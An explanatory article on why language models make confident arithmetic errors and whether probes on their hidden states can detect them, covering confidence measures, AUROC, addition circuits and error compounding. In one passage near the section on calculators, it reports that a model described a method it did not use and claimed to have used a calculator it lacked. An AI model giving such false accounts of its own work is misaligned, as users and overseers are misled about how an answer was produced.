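# Confident errors in mathematical reasoning and the limits of hidden-state error detectors

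## What a confident error is and how a hidden-state detector works

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text, including mathematics, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Their prose looks much the same whether the mathematics is right or wrong. A model that has to multiply 47 by 68 might write, "47 × 60 = 2,820 and 47 × 8 = 366, so the product is 3,186." But 47 × 8 is 376, and the product is 3,196. The sentence contains no hedge, and its last step correctly adds the two numbers before it. Mistakes of this sort are called confident errors: wrong answers to which a model gives high probability, or which it produces again when someone repeats the question. Anyone with a calculator can catch this one, but could someone without a calculator or an answer key catch it from the numbers inside the model as it wrote the line?

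A hidden-state detector is a small program that takes a model's internal activations as input and returns a score for the risk that the model's answer is wrong. It takes little compute to run because it needs no further samples from the model. However, it needs access to the model's internals and, usually, a set of answers labeled right or wrong to train on.

The strongest current models do mathematics at research level. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) report in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra settled 9 of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, with computer-checked proofs. Detector studies use much smaller models, mostly with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, whose published weights let researchers read the activations.

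### Four measures of confidence

The most direct measure of confidence is token probability. Before writing each token, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The confidence in an answer of n tokens is usually the geometric mean of their probabilities, (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n), so that long answers don't score lower just because they are long. If the model splits 3,186 into two tokens with probabilities 0.98 and 0.90, the confidence is √(0.98 × 0.90), or about 0.94.

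Each of these probabilities depends on all the text before it. Once the text contains 2,820 and 366, 3,186 is the right continuation, so its high probability does little to reveal the error in 366. The wording of the prompt also affects the probabilities. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took five open models' answers to factual questions and changed only the text before them. Average token confidence was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers.

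Another approach is to ask the model the same question many times. Models normally pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so repeated runs can produce different answers. The share of runs that produce the same answer is a measure of confidence. This method requires a full run per sample, and it cannot detect self-consistent errors, which are wrong answers that a model gives in every sample.

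One can also ask the model how sure it is and take the reply at face value. This can be done in any chat window, but the number depends on how one asks. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three formats for the request and does not treat stated confidence as a stable property of the model, because the number varied too much.

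The remaining measure has the model mark its own work. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model a question together with its own proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and read off the probability of "True". Later studies usually divide this by the combined probability of the two options:

P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False"))

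The four measures can disagree about a single answer, as these invented numbers for 3,186 show. The answer tokens have a probability of 0.94. Ten fresh samples give 3,186 six times and 3,196 four times, so agreement is 0.6. When a user asks, the model states 95% confidence. On the true-or-false question, when the model is again shown the line "47 × 8 = 366", it gives "True" a probability of only 0.3. The error is therefore confident by token probability and stated confidence, less so by agreement, and not at all by the true-or-false question. A report that a model "was confident" in a mistake should therefore specify the measure.

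### Calibration and ranking

A confidence measure is calibrated if its values match how often the answers are right, so that 80% of the answers given a confidence of 0.8 are right. Formally, P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1. To measure miscalibration, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between mean confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. This average is called the expected calibration error, and its best possible value is zero.

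Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, computed confidence from token probabilities for five open models on mathematical word problems. On the hardest of their three datasets, Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, got 35% of the answers right. Confidence from the answer tokens alone had a calibration error of 0.615, so the model must have been close to certain most of the time. Using the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole response, including the working, reduced the error to 0.320, evidently because the working contained some low-probability tokens that the final answer did not.

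Larger models are often overconfident too. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that no frontier model was well calibrated across the whole confidence scale when filling gaps in proofs, although GPT-5.2 had an error of only 0.008 at its highest confidence level. Khaitan and colleagues used conjectures that the model itself had picked as having at least a 50% chance of success. Its mean forecast of success was 61.7%, but it solved 10.3% of them.

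A detector can be useful without being calibrated, as long as it scores wrong answers higher than right ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a random right one, with ties counted as half. For example, if a detector gives three wrong answers scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three right answers scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, there are nine pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer at 0.9 outranks all three right ones, and those at 0.6 and 0.3 each outrank two. The detector therefore ranks seven of the nine pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

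AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would not change it. The conjecture forecasts could therefore be far too high and still have an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems for which it had forecast at least 0.75, and 5 of the other 70.

A detector with a respectable AUROC can still miss confident errors and raise many false alarms. In the worked example, an operator who flags every score above 0.5 catches the wrong answers at 0.9 and 0.6, raises a false alarm at 0.7, and misses the wrong answer at 0.3. If the detector's score follows the model's confidence, the missed answer is the confident error. When errors are rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the detector flags 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. It then raises 40 true alarms and 190 false ones.

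### From hidden states to a score

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. For each token, the model holds a vector, a list of numbers that every layer updates. The vector after a given layer is the token's hidden state, or activation, at that layer. A typical model with 7 billion parameters has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector.

The updates are additions. In the notation of *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for studying the insides of models, the vector x at layer l becomes

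x(l+1) = x(l) + A(x(l)) + F(x(l) + A(x(l)))

where A is the attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and F is the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The running sum is the residual stream. At any depth, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, it equals the token's initial vector plus everything that the blocks have added so far. A sign of trouble that one layer writes into the stream can thus survive for later layers, and for an outside observer, to read.

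The detector is a probe, a small classifier that takes hidden states as input. Researchers run the model on many problems, save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, and mark each answer right or wrong. They then train the classifier on this data without changing the model. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found the signal strongest at the tokens that spell out the answer. On a set of mathematics questions, with the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7b-instruct, their probe reached an AUROC of 0.92 at those tokens, against 0.74 at the last token of the response.

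One common probe is logistic regression. It turns a hidden state h into a probability:

P(right | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w is a vector of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) first subtracts the average activation and then uses a version without b, so that w defines a line through the origin.

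The other common probe needs no such fitting. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, average the hidden states that go with right answers, average those that go with wrong answers, and let w be the first average minus the second. With μ as the midpoint between the two averages,

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / |w|

which is how far h lies from the midpoint, measured along the line that joins the averages. A toy case with two numbers per vector shows the arithmetic. If the average for right answers is (2, 3) and for wrong answers (−1, −1), then w = (3, 4), |w| = 5 and μ = (0.5, 1). A new hidden state (1, −1) differs from μ by (0.5, −2), so its score is (0.5 × 3 − 2 × 4) / 5 = −1.3. It falls on the wrong-answer side. Reversing the sign gives a risk score.

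Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues preferred this plain method because it tests whether a single direction in the hidden states separates right answers from wrong ones. A more elaborate classifier might score higher, but much of its success could come from its own computation. On trivia questions, 160 examples were enough for a robust result.

But probes can pick up things other than correctness. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) fitted a class-mean probe while models answered the question "Is the proposed answer correct?", and it reached an AUROC of 0.815. When the question became "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", the same probe fell to 0.650, and the models' own yes-or-no replies reached 0.665. The researchers then found the few directions in which hidden states shift when only the instruction changes, and removed them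 from the probe. Its AUROC rose to 0.802, which shows that the information about correctness was still present but mixed with information about which word to output. They also added the probe's direction to the activations midway through the model, and the model's replies moved toward "correct". This intervention tests whether the model uses the information, whereas a probe alone shows only that the information is present in the activations.

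### Whether a statement is true and whether the model is right

Two probes with the same formula can be trained to predict different things, and discussions of "truth" in the activations often conflate them. One kind of probe is trained to tell true statements from false ones as the model reads statements such as "13 + 71 = 84". Arithmetic determines the labels, so they are the same for every model. Another kind is trained to predict whether the model's own answer to a question is right. These labels depend on the model as much as on the question, since a large model may get a sum right that a small one gets wrong.

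In *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, Duan, Yang and Tam (2024) gave LLaMA-2 models a question followed by either a right or a wrong answer and compared the hidden states. The final hidden state moved further from its position after the question when the answer was right than when it was wrong. But the answers came from the datasets, not the models, so the result is only indirect evidence about whether a model's own errors are reflected in its hidden states.

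A direction that marks "47 × 68 = 3,186" as false when a user types it may fail when the model has just reasoned its way to that answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) gives some reason to expect this. It compares models' confidence in an answer when it appears as the user's and when it appears as their own. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer appeared as the user's and as high as 60% when it appeared as the model's.

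A probe trained to predict whether a model will answer correctly may read the activations at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. Such a probe could do well just by recognising hard questions. To check this, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained other classifiers on vectors that a separate model produced from the question's text alone. These classifiers did slightly better than the probe on trivia similar to the training data but clearly worse on other factual topics, which suggests that the activations contain information specific to the model being probed.

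### The early studies and their common assumption

Research on detectors assumes that a model's internal states differ between right and wrong answers. Kadavath and colleagues found early support for this. Besides testing P(True), they trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether the models would answer it correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, counted how many were right, and trained an extra output on the counts. The 52-billion-parameter predictor had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions and 0.928 on simple arithmetic, but only 0.624 on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school word problems. The training changed the whole model, so the predictor was not strictly a probe.

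In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network to classify sentences as true or false from a frozen language model's hidden states. They used 6,084 sentences on subjects such as cities, animals and chemical elements, and always tested the network on a subject left out of its training. The network labelled 71% to 83% of the sentences correctly, depending on the language model.

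They also gave a reason to expect the trace. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a model is likely to continue by calling this an old misconception, while after the true version it is more likely to go on to the other planets. Whether a sentence is true helps to predict the next one, so a good predictor ought to keep track of it. This argument is persuasive for well-known falsehoods but weaker for 47 × 68 = 3,186, which hardly any text on the internet corrects, so experiments have to settle whether the trace exists for arithmetic.

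Orgad and colleagues tested error detection on answers that the models themselves had written, including answers to mathematics questions. With Mistral-7b-instruct, P(True) scored 0.48 on the mathematics questions, no better than guessing, and 0.60 when they scored only the answer itself. The best token-probability measure in their main comparison scored 0.71, and the probe scored 0.92. With Llama 3 8B the gap was narrower, at 0.89 against 0.95. They also used the probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to each question, which raised accuracy, most of all on questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer. These results are fairly strong evidence for an internal trace of errors, although the probes seldom carried over from one kind of task to another.

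Later comparisons have been less favorable to probes. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on the same responses. The table shows AUROC for five of the detectors on two of the models, averaged over two sets of mathematical word problems. The probe is Azaria and Mitchell's, trained separately on each dataset.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.66 | 0.59 |
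| Agreement across samples (similar wording) | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Token probability | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Model's own true/false judgement | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.83 | 0.77 |

The probe leads slightly on the Llama model, but on Qwen3-14B it ranks behind a simple check of how similar the sampled responses look. The ranking of the other measures also varies. Stated confidence is the weakest in both columns, but *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that it beat agreement between two samples, which had an AUROC of 0.705 on mathematics, in models that write out long reasoning before they answer.

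## How a model's arithmetic can give a wrong digit high probability

A hidden-state detector can catch an error only if the calculation behind it leaves a trace in the activations. When a model writes "47 × 8 = 366", it computes 366 in one pass through its layers, or in one pass per token if it splits the number. Researchers have analyzed such passes, mostly for addition in open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They found that the model runs many small calculations in parallel, and that each one raises the scores of the answers it fits. If several of these calculations favor the same wrong digit, that digit can get a probability close to 1.

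### One pass from the operands to the answer

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced how four models, chiefly Llama3-8B, process prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Llama3-8B reads this prompt as four tokens: the two numbers, the minus sign and the equals sign. The researchers used activation patching to find out which components matter. They ran the model on an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and saved one component's output. Then they ran it on "226 − 68 =", replaced that component's output with the saved one, and measured how far the probabilities shifted from 158 toward 38. A large shift means that the component takes part in the calculation.

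In the first layer, the feed-forward block adds details to each number's vector, such as that the number ends in 8 or is greater than 100. A few attention heads then move information about both numbers and the operator to the equals sign. From layer 16 of 32 onward, the feed-forward blocks at the equals sign build the answer, and a linear probe could read it with high accuracy only from that layer on. The model kept 96% of its performance when the researchers replaced the outputs of all the other components with their averages.

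GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, follows the same order. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the numbers to the last token. Feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 combine them, and blocks in layers 19 to 27 turn the sum into scores for the possible answers. The number of layers is fixed, so a sum with many carries gets no more computation per token than 2 + 2.

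### Many partial rules

Each of the thousands of neurons in a feed-forward block responds to some pattern in its input and, when active, adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream, which raises the scores of some answers. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for correct arithmetic, and that most of these respond to simple numerical patterns. One is strongly active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the result is a multiple of 8, or when its tens digit is 6. For "226 − 68 =", many neurons each raise the score of 158 slightly, though no single neuron identifies it as the answer. The researchers call this method a "bag of heuristics".

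The researchers tested the account by switching neurons off. On problems to which a rule applied, switching off that rule's neurons cut accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and it lowered accuracy less on other problems. The model kept most of its accuracy because other rules still supported the right answer. Switching off neurons from several of the rules relevant to a problem lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from irrelevant rules.

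Researchers compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong to see why the method sometimes fails. The failed problems had more applicable rule neurons on average, so a shortage of rules did not cause the errors, but these neurons together added slightly less to the right answer's score. A monitor that counted applicable rules would give no warning of these errors. The comparison does not include the score of the wrong answer the model chose, so it does not show how confident the errors were.

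### Numbers as positions on circles

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) studies how models store numbers, starting from a pattern in their mistakes. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. If the model stored a number as a single quantity, like a length, noise should mostly produce answers close to the correct one.

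They found instead that models store each digit as a position on a circle. The digit t corresponds to the point

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

so that 9 lies next to 0, as on a clock face with ten hours. Probes for these points recovered all the digits of a number with an accuracy of 0.91 for Llama 3 8B and 0.92 for Mistral 7B, while a probe for the whole value succeeded less than 1% of the time. It is less certain how far the model relies on the circles. Levy and Geva turned one digit halfway round its circle, which should change 375 to 325, and had the model add 0 to the altered number. The output was exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and close to it in about half. This is far above chance, but the model may also hold the number in some other form.

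Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a code for the number as a whole, which they call a helix. It combines circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100 with a straight line for the number's size. On a circle with period T, the number a sits at the angle 360° × a/T, so adding two numbers means adding their angles. On the circle with period 10, the number 7 sits at 252° and 5 sits at 180°. These angles add up to 432°, which is a full turn plus 72°, the position of 2. The circle gives the last digit of 7 + 5 = 12 but not the 10, which has to come from the circle with period 100 or the line.

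Researchers tested the helix by giving GPT-J a sum with a changed first number, then inserting activations rebuilt from the original number's helix. This raised the original answer's score by 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the original activations, so the helix contains most of what the model uses for addition. They could not isolate the step that adds the angles, and the evidence was weaker for Llama3.1-8B.

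Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, later located an addition step in Llama-3.1-8B, consisting of 28 neurons in layer 18. These neurons fall into groups that each handle a different period. The model also uses them for questions such as "What month is six months after August?", where it adds 6 and 8 and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers transplanted activations from this question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14. Such transplants often produced the correct sum even when the model had named the wrong month in the original question. The researchers could also change the answer by turning the circles, but only after enlarging them tenfold. For this reason, Goodfire, an interpretability company involved in the work, calls the story incomplete in its summary, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*.

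Circular codes make some errors more likely than others. The numbers 14, 24 and 114 occupy the same positions on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. If the information about size is weak or wrong, correct calculations on all three circles support 24 as strongly as 14. GPT-J's errors fit this explanation. It got 19.5% of the sums of two numbers below 100 wrong, and of its wrong numeric answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. In the transplants from the month questions, 114 sometimes ranked above 14.

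Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the errors arise in the later layers, which turn the sum into answer scores. These scores rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer also get high scores. They first suspected failed carries, but sums that needed a carry were not significantly more common among the answers that were 10 too low.

Not every model develops circles. In *Convergent Evolution*, a 2026 study of number representations, a probe could read the last digit with 84% accuracy from the initial vectors of a model trained on nine-digit addition, but with only 11% accuracy, close to guessing, for a model trained on three-digit addition.

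### Rough size and last digit

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the sum as about 92. Another finds the last digit in what amounts to a memorized table, where 6 and 9 give 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 nearest to 92. If the estimate had been 89, the nearest such number would have been 85. A small shift in the estimate can therefore make the answer wrong by ten while the last digit stays correct.

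An experiment supports the claim that the model uses this table. Anthropic's researchers found the same 6 + 9 entry active when the model predicted the publication year of a journal volume. When they replaced it with the entry for 9 + 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. They also asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, and it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1 instead, so a user who relied on this explanation would look for an error in the wrong place.

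These accounts overlap a good deal. A neuron that responds to results ending in 5 is a partial rule, but it also marks a point on the circle with period 10 and could belong to a last-digit path. The accounts disagree about how reliable the addition is. Nikankin and colleagues see a collection of memorized rules that cannot replace a proper algorithm. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) treats the adder in Llama-3.1-8B as general and reliable, although each of its parallel calculations is ambiguous on its own. The model got 98% of Kantamneni and Tegmark's sums right, which is high for a collection of partial rules but low for an exact algorithm. Transformers can add exactly, as *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) shows with a small one whose method for adding whole numbers the researchers fully verified.

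### A carry that a short rule misses

People usually add from right to left, but a model writes the answer from left to right. To write the first digit of 147 + 255 correctly, it has to compute whether the tens will produce a carry. The hundreds digits add up to 1 + 2 = 3, and the tens digits to 4 + 5 = 9, one short of a carry. The ones digits add up to 7 + 5 = 12, which carries a 1 to the tens. That makes the tens 10, which carries a 1 to the hundreds. The first digit of the answer, 402, therefore depends on the last digits of the two numbers.

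Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models take into account only the next column to the right. If the digits in that column add up to t, the carry out of it is either

⌊t/10⌋ or ⌊(t + 1)/10⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. The second value applies if the column itself receives a carry, which the rule leaves out. When t is 8 or less, both values are 0, and when t is 10 or more, both are 1. Only t = 9 leaves the carry open, and the proposed rule then chooses at random. For 147 + 255 it gives 3 half the time and 4 half the time.

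The researchers compared the rule with the behavior of Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit per token. The table shows how often the models got the first digit right on 100 sums of each kind.

| Kind of sum | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 = 355 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Carry from the ones to the tens only | 236 + 125 = 361 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Carry from the tens to the hundreds | 252 + 163 = 415 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
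| Tens add up to 9, carry from the ones | 246 + 155 = 401 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Tens add up to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 = 398 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The errors occur where the rule predicts them, but there are fewer than it predicts. When the tens add up to 9, random choice would be right about half the time. The models do better, so they must use some information about the ones. Over all sums of two three-digit numbers, Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the rule should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the 94.6% for Mistral and 97.1% for Gemma. But this calculation treats all 19 possible values of t as equally common. Because 10 of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9, the rule should be right about 95% of the time, which is still reasonably close to the models' results, though the match is less exact than the published figure suggests.

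Llama-3 did these sums accurately because it writes a three-digit answer as a single token. Its accuracy dropped in the same way on six-digit numbers, which take two tokens, when a carry had to pass through a column that added up to 9. Adding more numbers is harder for all three models because the carries can be larger. Mistral's accuracy on the whole answer fell from 93% for two numbers to 42% for four.

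The evidence for the rule is correlational. When Mistral and Gemma were about to write the first digit, probes could read the answer's last digit from their hidden states less than 24% of the time. One would expect this if the models mostly left out the ones digits, but the researchers did not alter the activations to test whether they did.

### How agreeing rules produce a sharp probability

A model turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is

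p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + …)

where the sum in the denominator runs over all tokens. Suppose that a model is about to write the first digit of 147 + 255 and that only the ten digits matter. Since the hundreds digits add up to 3, the answer must begin with 3 or 4, and each of these starts with a score of 4. The other eight digits have a score of 0. Four partial rules then add 1 point each to either 3 or 4. With these invented numbers, the probabilities come out as follows.

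| Rules that support 3 | Rules that support 4 | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When all four rules support the wrong digit, 3, its score is 8 and its probability is e^8 / (e^8 + e^4 + 8) = 2,981 / (2,981 + 55 + 8) ≈ 0.98. If all four had supported the right digit, 4, it would have received the same probability. Each extra point of difference between two scores multiplies the odds by about 2.7, whether or not the rule behind it is right. When the rules are evenly divided, they produce a tie that is visible in the token probabilities.

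Adding up points like this would be reasonable if each rule supplied independent evidence, but rules that leave out the ones digits all fail on the same sums. One rule might respond to the fact that 4 + 5 is less than 10, another to the fact that 140 + 250 is less than 400, and another to the similarity with 143 + 255, which is 398. These facts are all true, but they reflect the same incomplete information, and each still adds to the score for the digit 3. The model can become very confident without using the ones digits, which decide the answer.

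It is not known how often this happens in Mistral and Gemma. The error rates in the carry experiment could come from a model that gave 3 and 4 almost equal probability, or from one that gave 0.98 to the wrong digit on a quarter of the difficult sums. Baeumel and colleagues report accuracy but no token probabilities. They sampled at a low temperature, where a model nearly always writes its most probable token, so the wrong digits usually ranked first, though perhaps by a small margin.

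The model is probably less confident when it makes errors of ten. If the small circles support 14 and 114 equally, both should receive substantial probability, and Feucht and colleagues saw both probabilities rise in their transplants. Token probability has a fair chance of catching such an error, but little chance when nearly all the rules favor the same wrong number.

### Why multiplication is harder

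In a product, the middle digits depend on many pairs of digits at once. Number the digits of a and b from the right, starting at 0. Column k of the product is

s_k = the sum of a_i × b_j over all pairs with i + j = k

plus the carry from column k − 1. For 47 × 68, column 0 is 7 × 8 = 56, which gives the digit 6 and a carry of 5. Column 1 is 4 × 8 + 7 × 6 + 5 = 79, which gives 9 and a carry of 7. Column 2 is 4 × 6 + 7 = 31, so the product is 3,196. When both numbers have four digits, column 3 already contains four products of digits and a carry that depends on six more.

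In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on four-digit multiplication. Trained only on problems and answers, a two-layer model got less than 1% of the products right, and a 12-layer model did no better. The models learned the three lowest digits and the highest one but never the four in between. The researchers trained another two-layer model on examples with written intermediate results, then gradually deleted these so that the model had to do the steps internally, and it reached 100% accuracy. Its first layer computed products of digit pairs and stored them at earlier tokens, and its second layer retrieved the ones needed for each digit of the answer.

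This description of the successful model relies largely on attention patterns and probes, which provide correlational evidence, but two experiments support the diagnosis of the failure. When Bai and colleagues changed single digits of the input, the middle digits of the ordinary model's output were not affected as they should have been. When they added a training target that made the model predict the running total in each column, it learned to multiply without written steps.

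*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that such distant connections come from writing numbers in a single line, not from multiplication itself. If the products of digits are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step involves only neighboring cells, and a model with 321 parameters can do the multiplication. Language models read numbers as a line of text, however, so they face the difficulty whichever view is right.

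Larger models handle small products well. In Nikankin and colleagues' tests, with operands up to 300 and answers up to about 1,000, Llama3-8B got 84% of multiplications right, compared with 97% of additions. Llama3-70B got 99% of the multiplications right. None of these studies establishes how much probability the models gave to the wrong digits. When a model cannot work out a digit, it gets the lowest training loss by spreading its probability over the possible digits, so a model trained at length on a type of product it cannot do might well give no single digit a high probability.

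### Written working and calculators

Written steps reduce what a model has to do in each pass. If it writes "7 + 5 = 12, carry 1" and then "4 + 5 + 1 = 10, carry 1", the carry into the hundreds is already in the text, and the model can compute 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 without looking ahead. When multiplying, it can also write down each partial result before adding them. But each short calculation still comes from the same kind of pass, so mistakes such as 47 × 8 = 366 become rarer but still occur. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency* describes written steps as only a partial remedy because they leave the numbers in a single line.

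A calculator or a short program prevents such errors if the model enters the right expression. Bai and colleagues note that some recent commercial models may rely on such tools to multiply large numbers correctly, so a correct product does not prove that the network itself can multiply. The model's text does not reliably show whether it used a tool. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none.

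When current models use tools, their remaining errors are more likely to come from choosing the wrong thing to calculate. If the formula is wrong, a calculator still evaluates it exactly, and the model copies the result into its answer, likely with high probability. The model's hidden states then contain no arithmetic error for a detector to find.

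## How one wrong step leads to a confident final answer

Because a language model predicts each token from the text so far, a mistake in its working can give a wrong answer a high probability, as 366 did for 3,186 in the 47 × 68 example. The same thing can happen across the steps of a word problem. Suppose someone asks a model for the total value of 37 red pens and 48 blue pens at $4 each. The model writes "37 + 48 = 75" and then "75 × 4 = 300, so the pens are worth $300." The sum should be 85 and the answer $340. But 75 × 4 is 300, so the second step follows from the first, and the model gives "300" a probability close to 1.

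### Later steps build on the wrong number

Experiments confirm that models usually calculate from the written number, even when it is wrong. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to multiply in written steps. They then replaced one intermediate result with a random number and had the model continue. In one example, they changed a carry from 2 to 4 while the model was multiplying 8,493 by 7. The correct product is 59,451, but the model wrote 59,471, which is the result the changed carry produces. The most common exceptions were multiplications by 0 or 1, where the model took a shortcut and did not use the written digits.

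Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested a simpler calculation over a longer text. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode switched off, numbered the records in a ledger and made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one number in the model's own earlier output by 10, about 100 records into the ledger. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and had not corrected itself 20 steps later, although the earlier records it needed for a recount were still in the context. When a reminder of the true count came before every message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps.

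Anyone who trains a detector has to decide how to label a step like "75 × 4 = 300". In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) treat every step after the first error as wrong, even if it looks plausible. They also allow that hidden states may return to normal after that error. If they do, a detector that responds to bad arithmetic would have its best chance of catching the mistake at the step that produced the 75, but finding the step that ruined a long solution has proved difficult.

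### Improbable slips and probable slips

The final "300" looks equally certain whether the 75 was an unlikely sample or the model's most probable token. Other measures of confidence can distinguish the two cases. The numbers below are invented for a 200-token solution in which every token except the 75 has a probability of 0.99.

| | Improbable slip | Probable slip |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 75 when the model wrote it | 0.05 | 0.90 |
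| Geometric mean over all 200 tokens | 0.975 | 0.990 |
| Share of fresh runs that repeat the slip | 5% | 90% |
| Chance that ten fresh runs all repeat it | almost 0 | 35% |

If the slip was improbable, the model gave most of the probability to 85 but happened to pick 75. This barely lowers the average token probability over the whole solution, which is 0.975, compared with 0.990 for a solution without a slip. In a solution of only 20 tokens, the same slip would lower the average to 0.85. The lowest token probability would still reveal the slip, but correct solutions also contain improbable tokens, because a sentence can be worded in many ways. Asking the model again works better, since 19 out of 20 new runs avoid the slip.

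If the slip was probable, the average matches a correct solution's to three decimal places. Asking again gives 300 about nine times out of ten, so a user who takes a majority vote will trust the wrong answer more than before. If the model always writes its most probable token, it avoids the improbable slip but always makes the probable one.

The difference between the two measures also follows from the formula for the probability of an answer:

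P(answer | question) = the sum over all traces of P(trace | question) × P(answer | question, trace)

where a trace is one possible sequence of written steps. Agreement across samples estimates the left side. The token probability of "300" is only the last factor, for the one trace that the model happened to write. In the improbable case, that factor is 0.99 while the left side is about 0.05.

### The compounding formula

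Even a small error rate per step can add up over a long solution. If each step is right with probability p and the steps are independent, two steps are both right with probability p × p, and n steps are all right with probability

P(all n steps right) = pⁿ

If each step is 98% reliable, the chance of getting all 20 steps right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate how many steps a model can take before its chance of success falls to s. The answer is ln(s) / ln(p), where p is the reliability of each step. For a 50% chance, that is 34 steps at 98% reliability and 69 at 99%, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps.

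The formula has also served as an argument that language models must fail at long outputs. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes this argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, among others. With an error rate of 1% per token, only 37% of 100-token outputs would be correct. But the argument assumes that every token is equally risky. *Beyond Exponential Decay* proposes that most errors occur at a small number of key tokens and that this number grows more slowly than the text:

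P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

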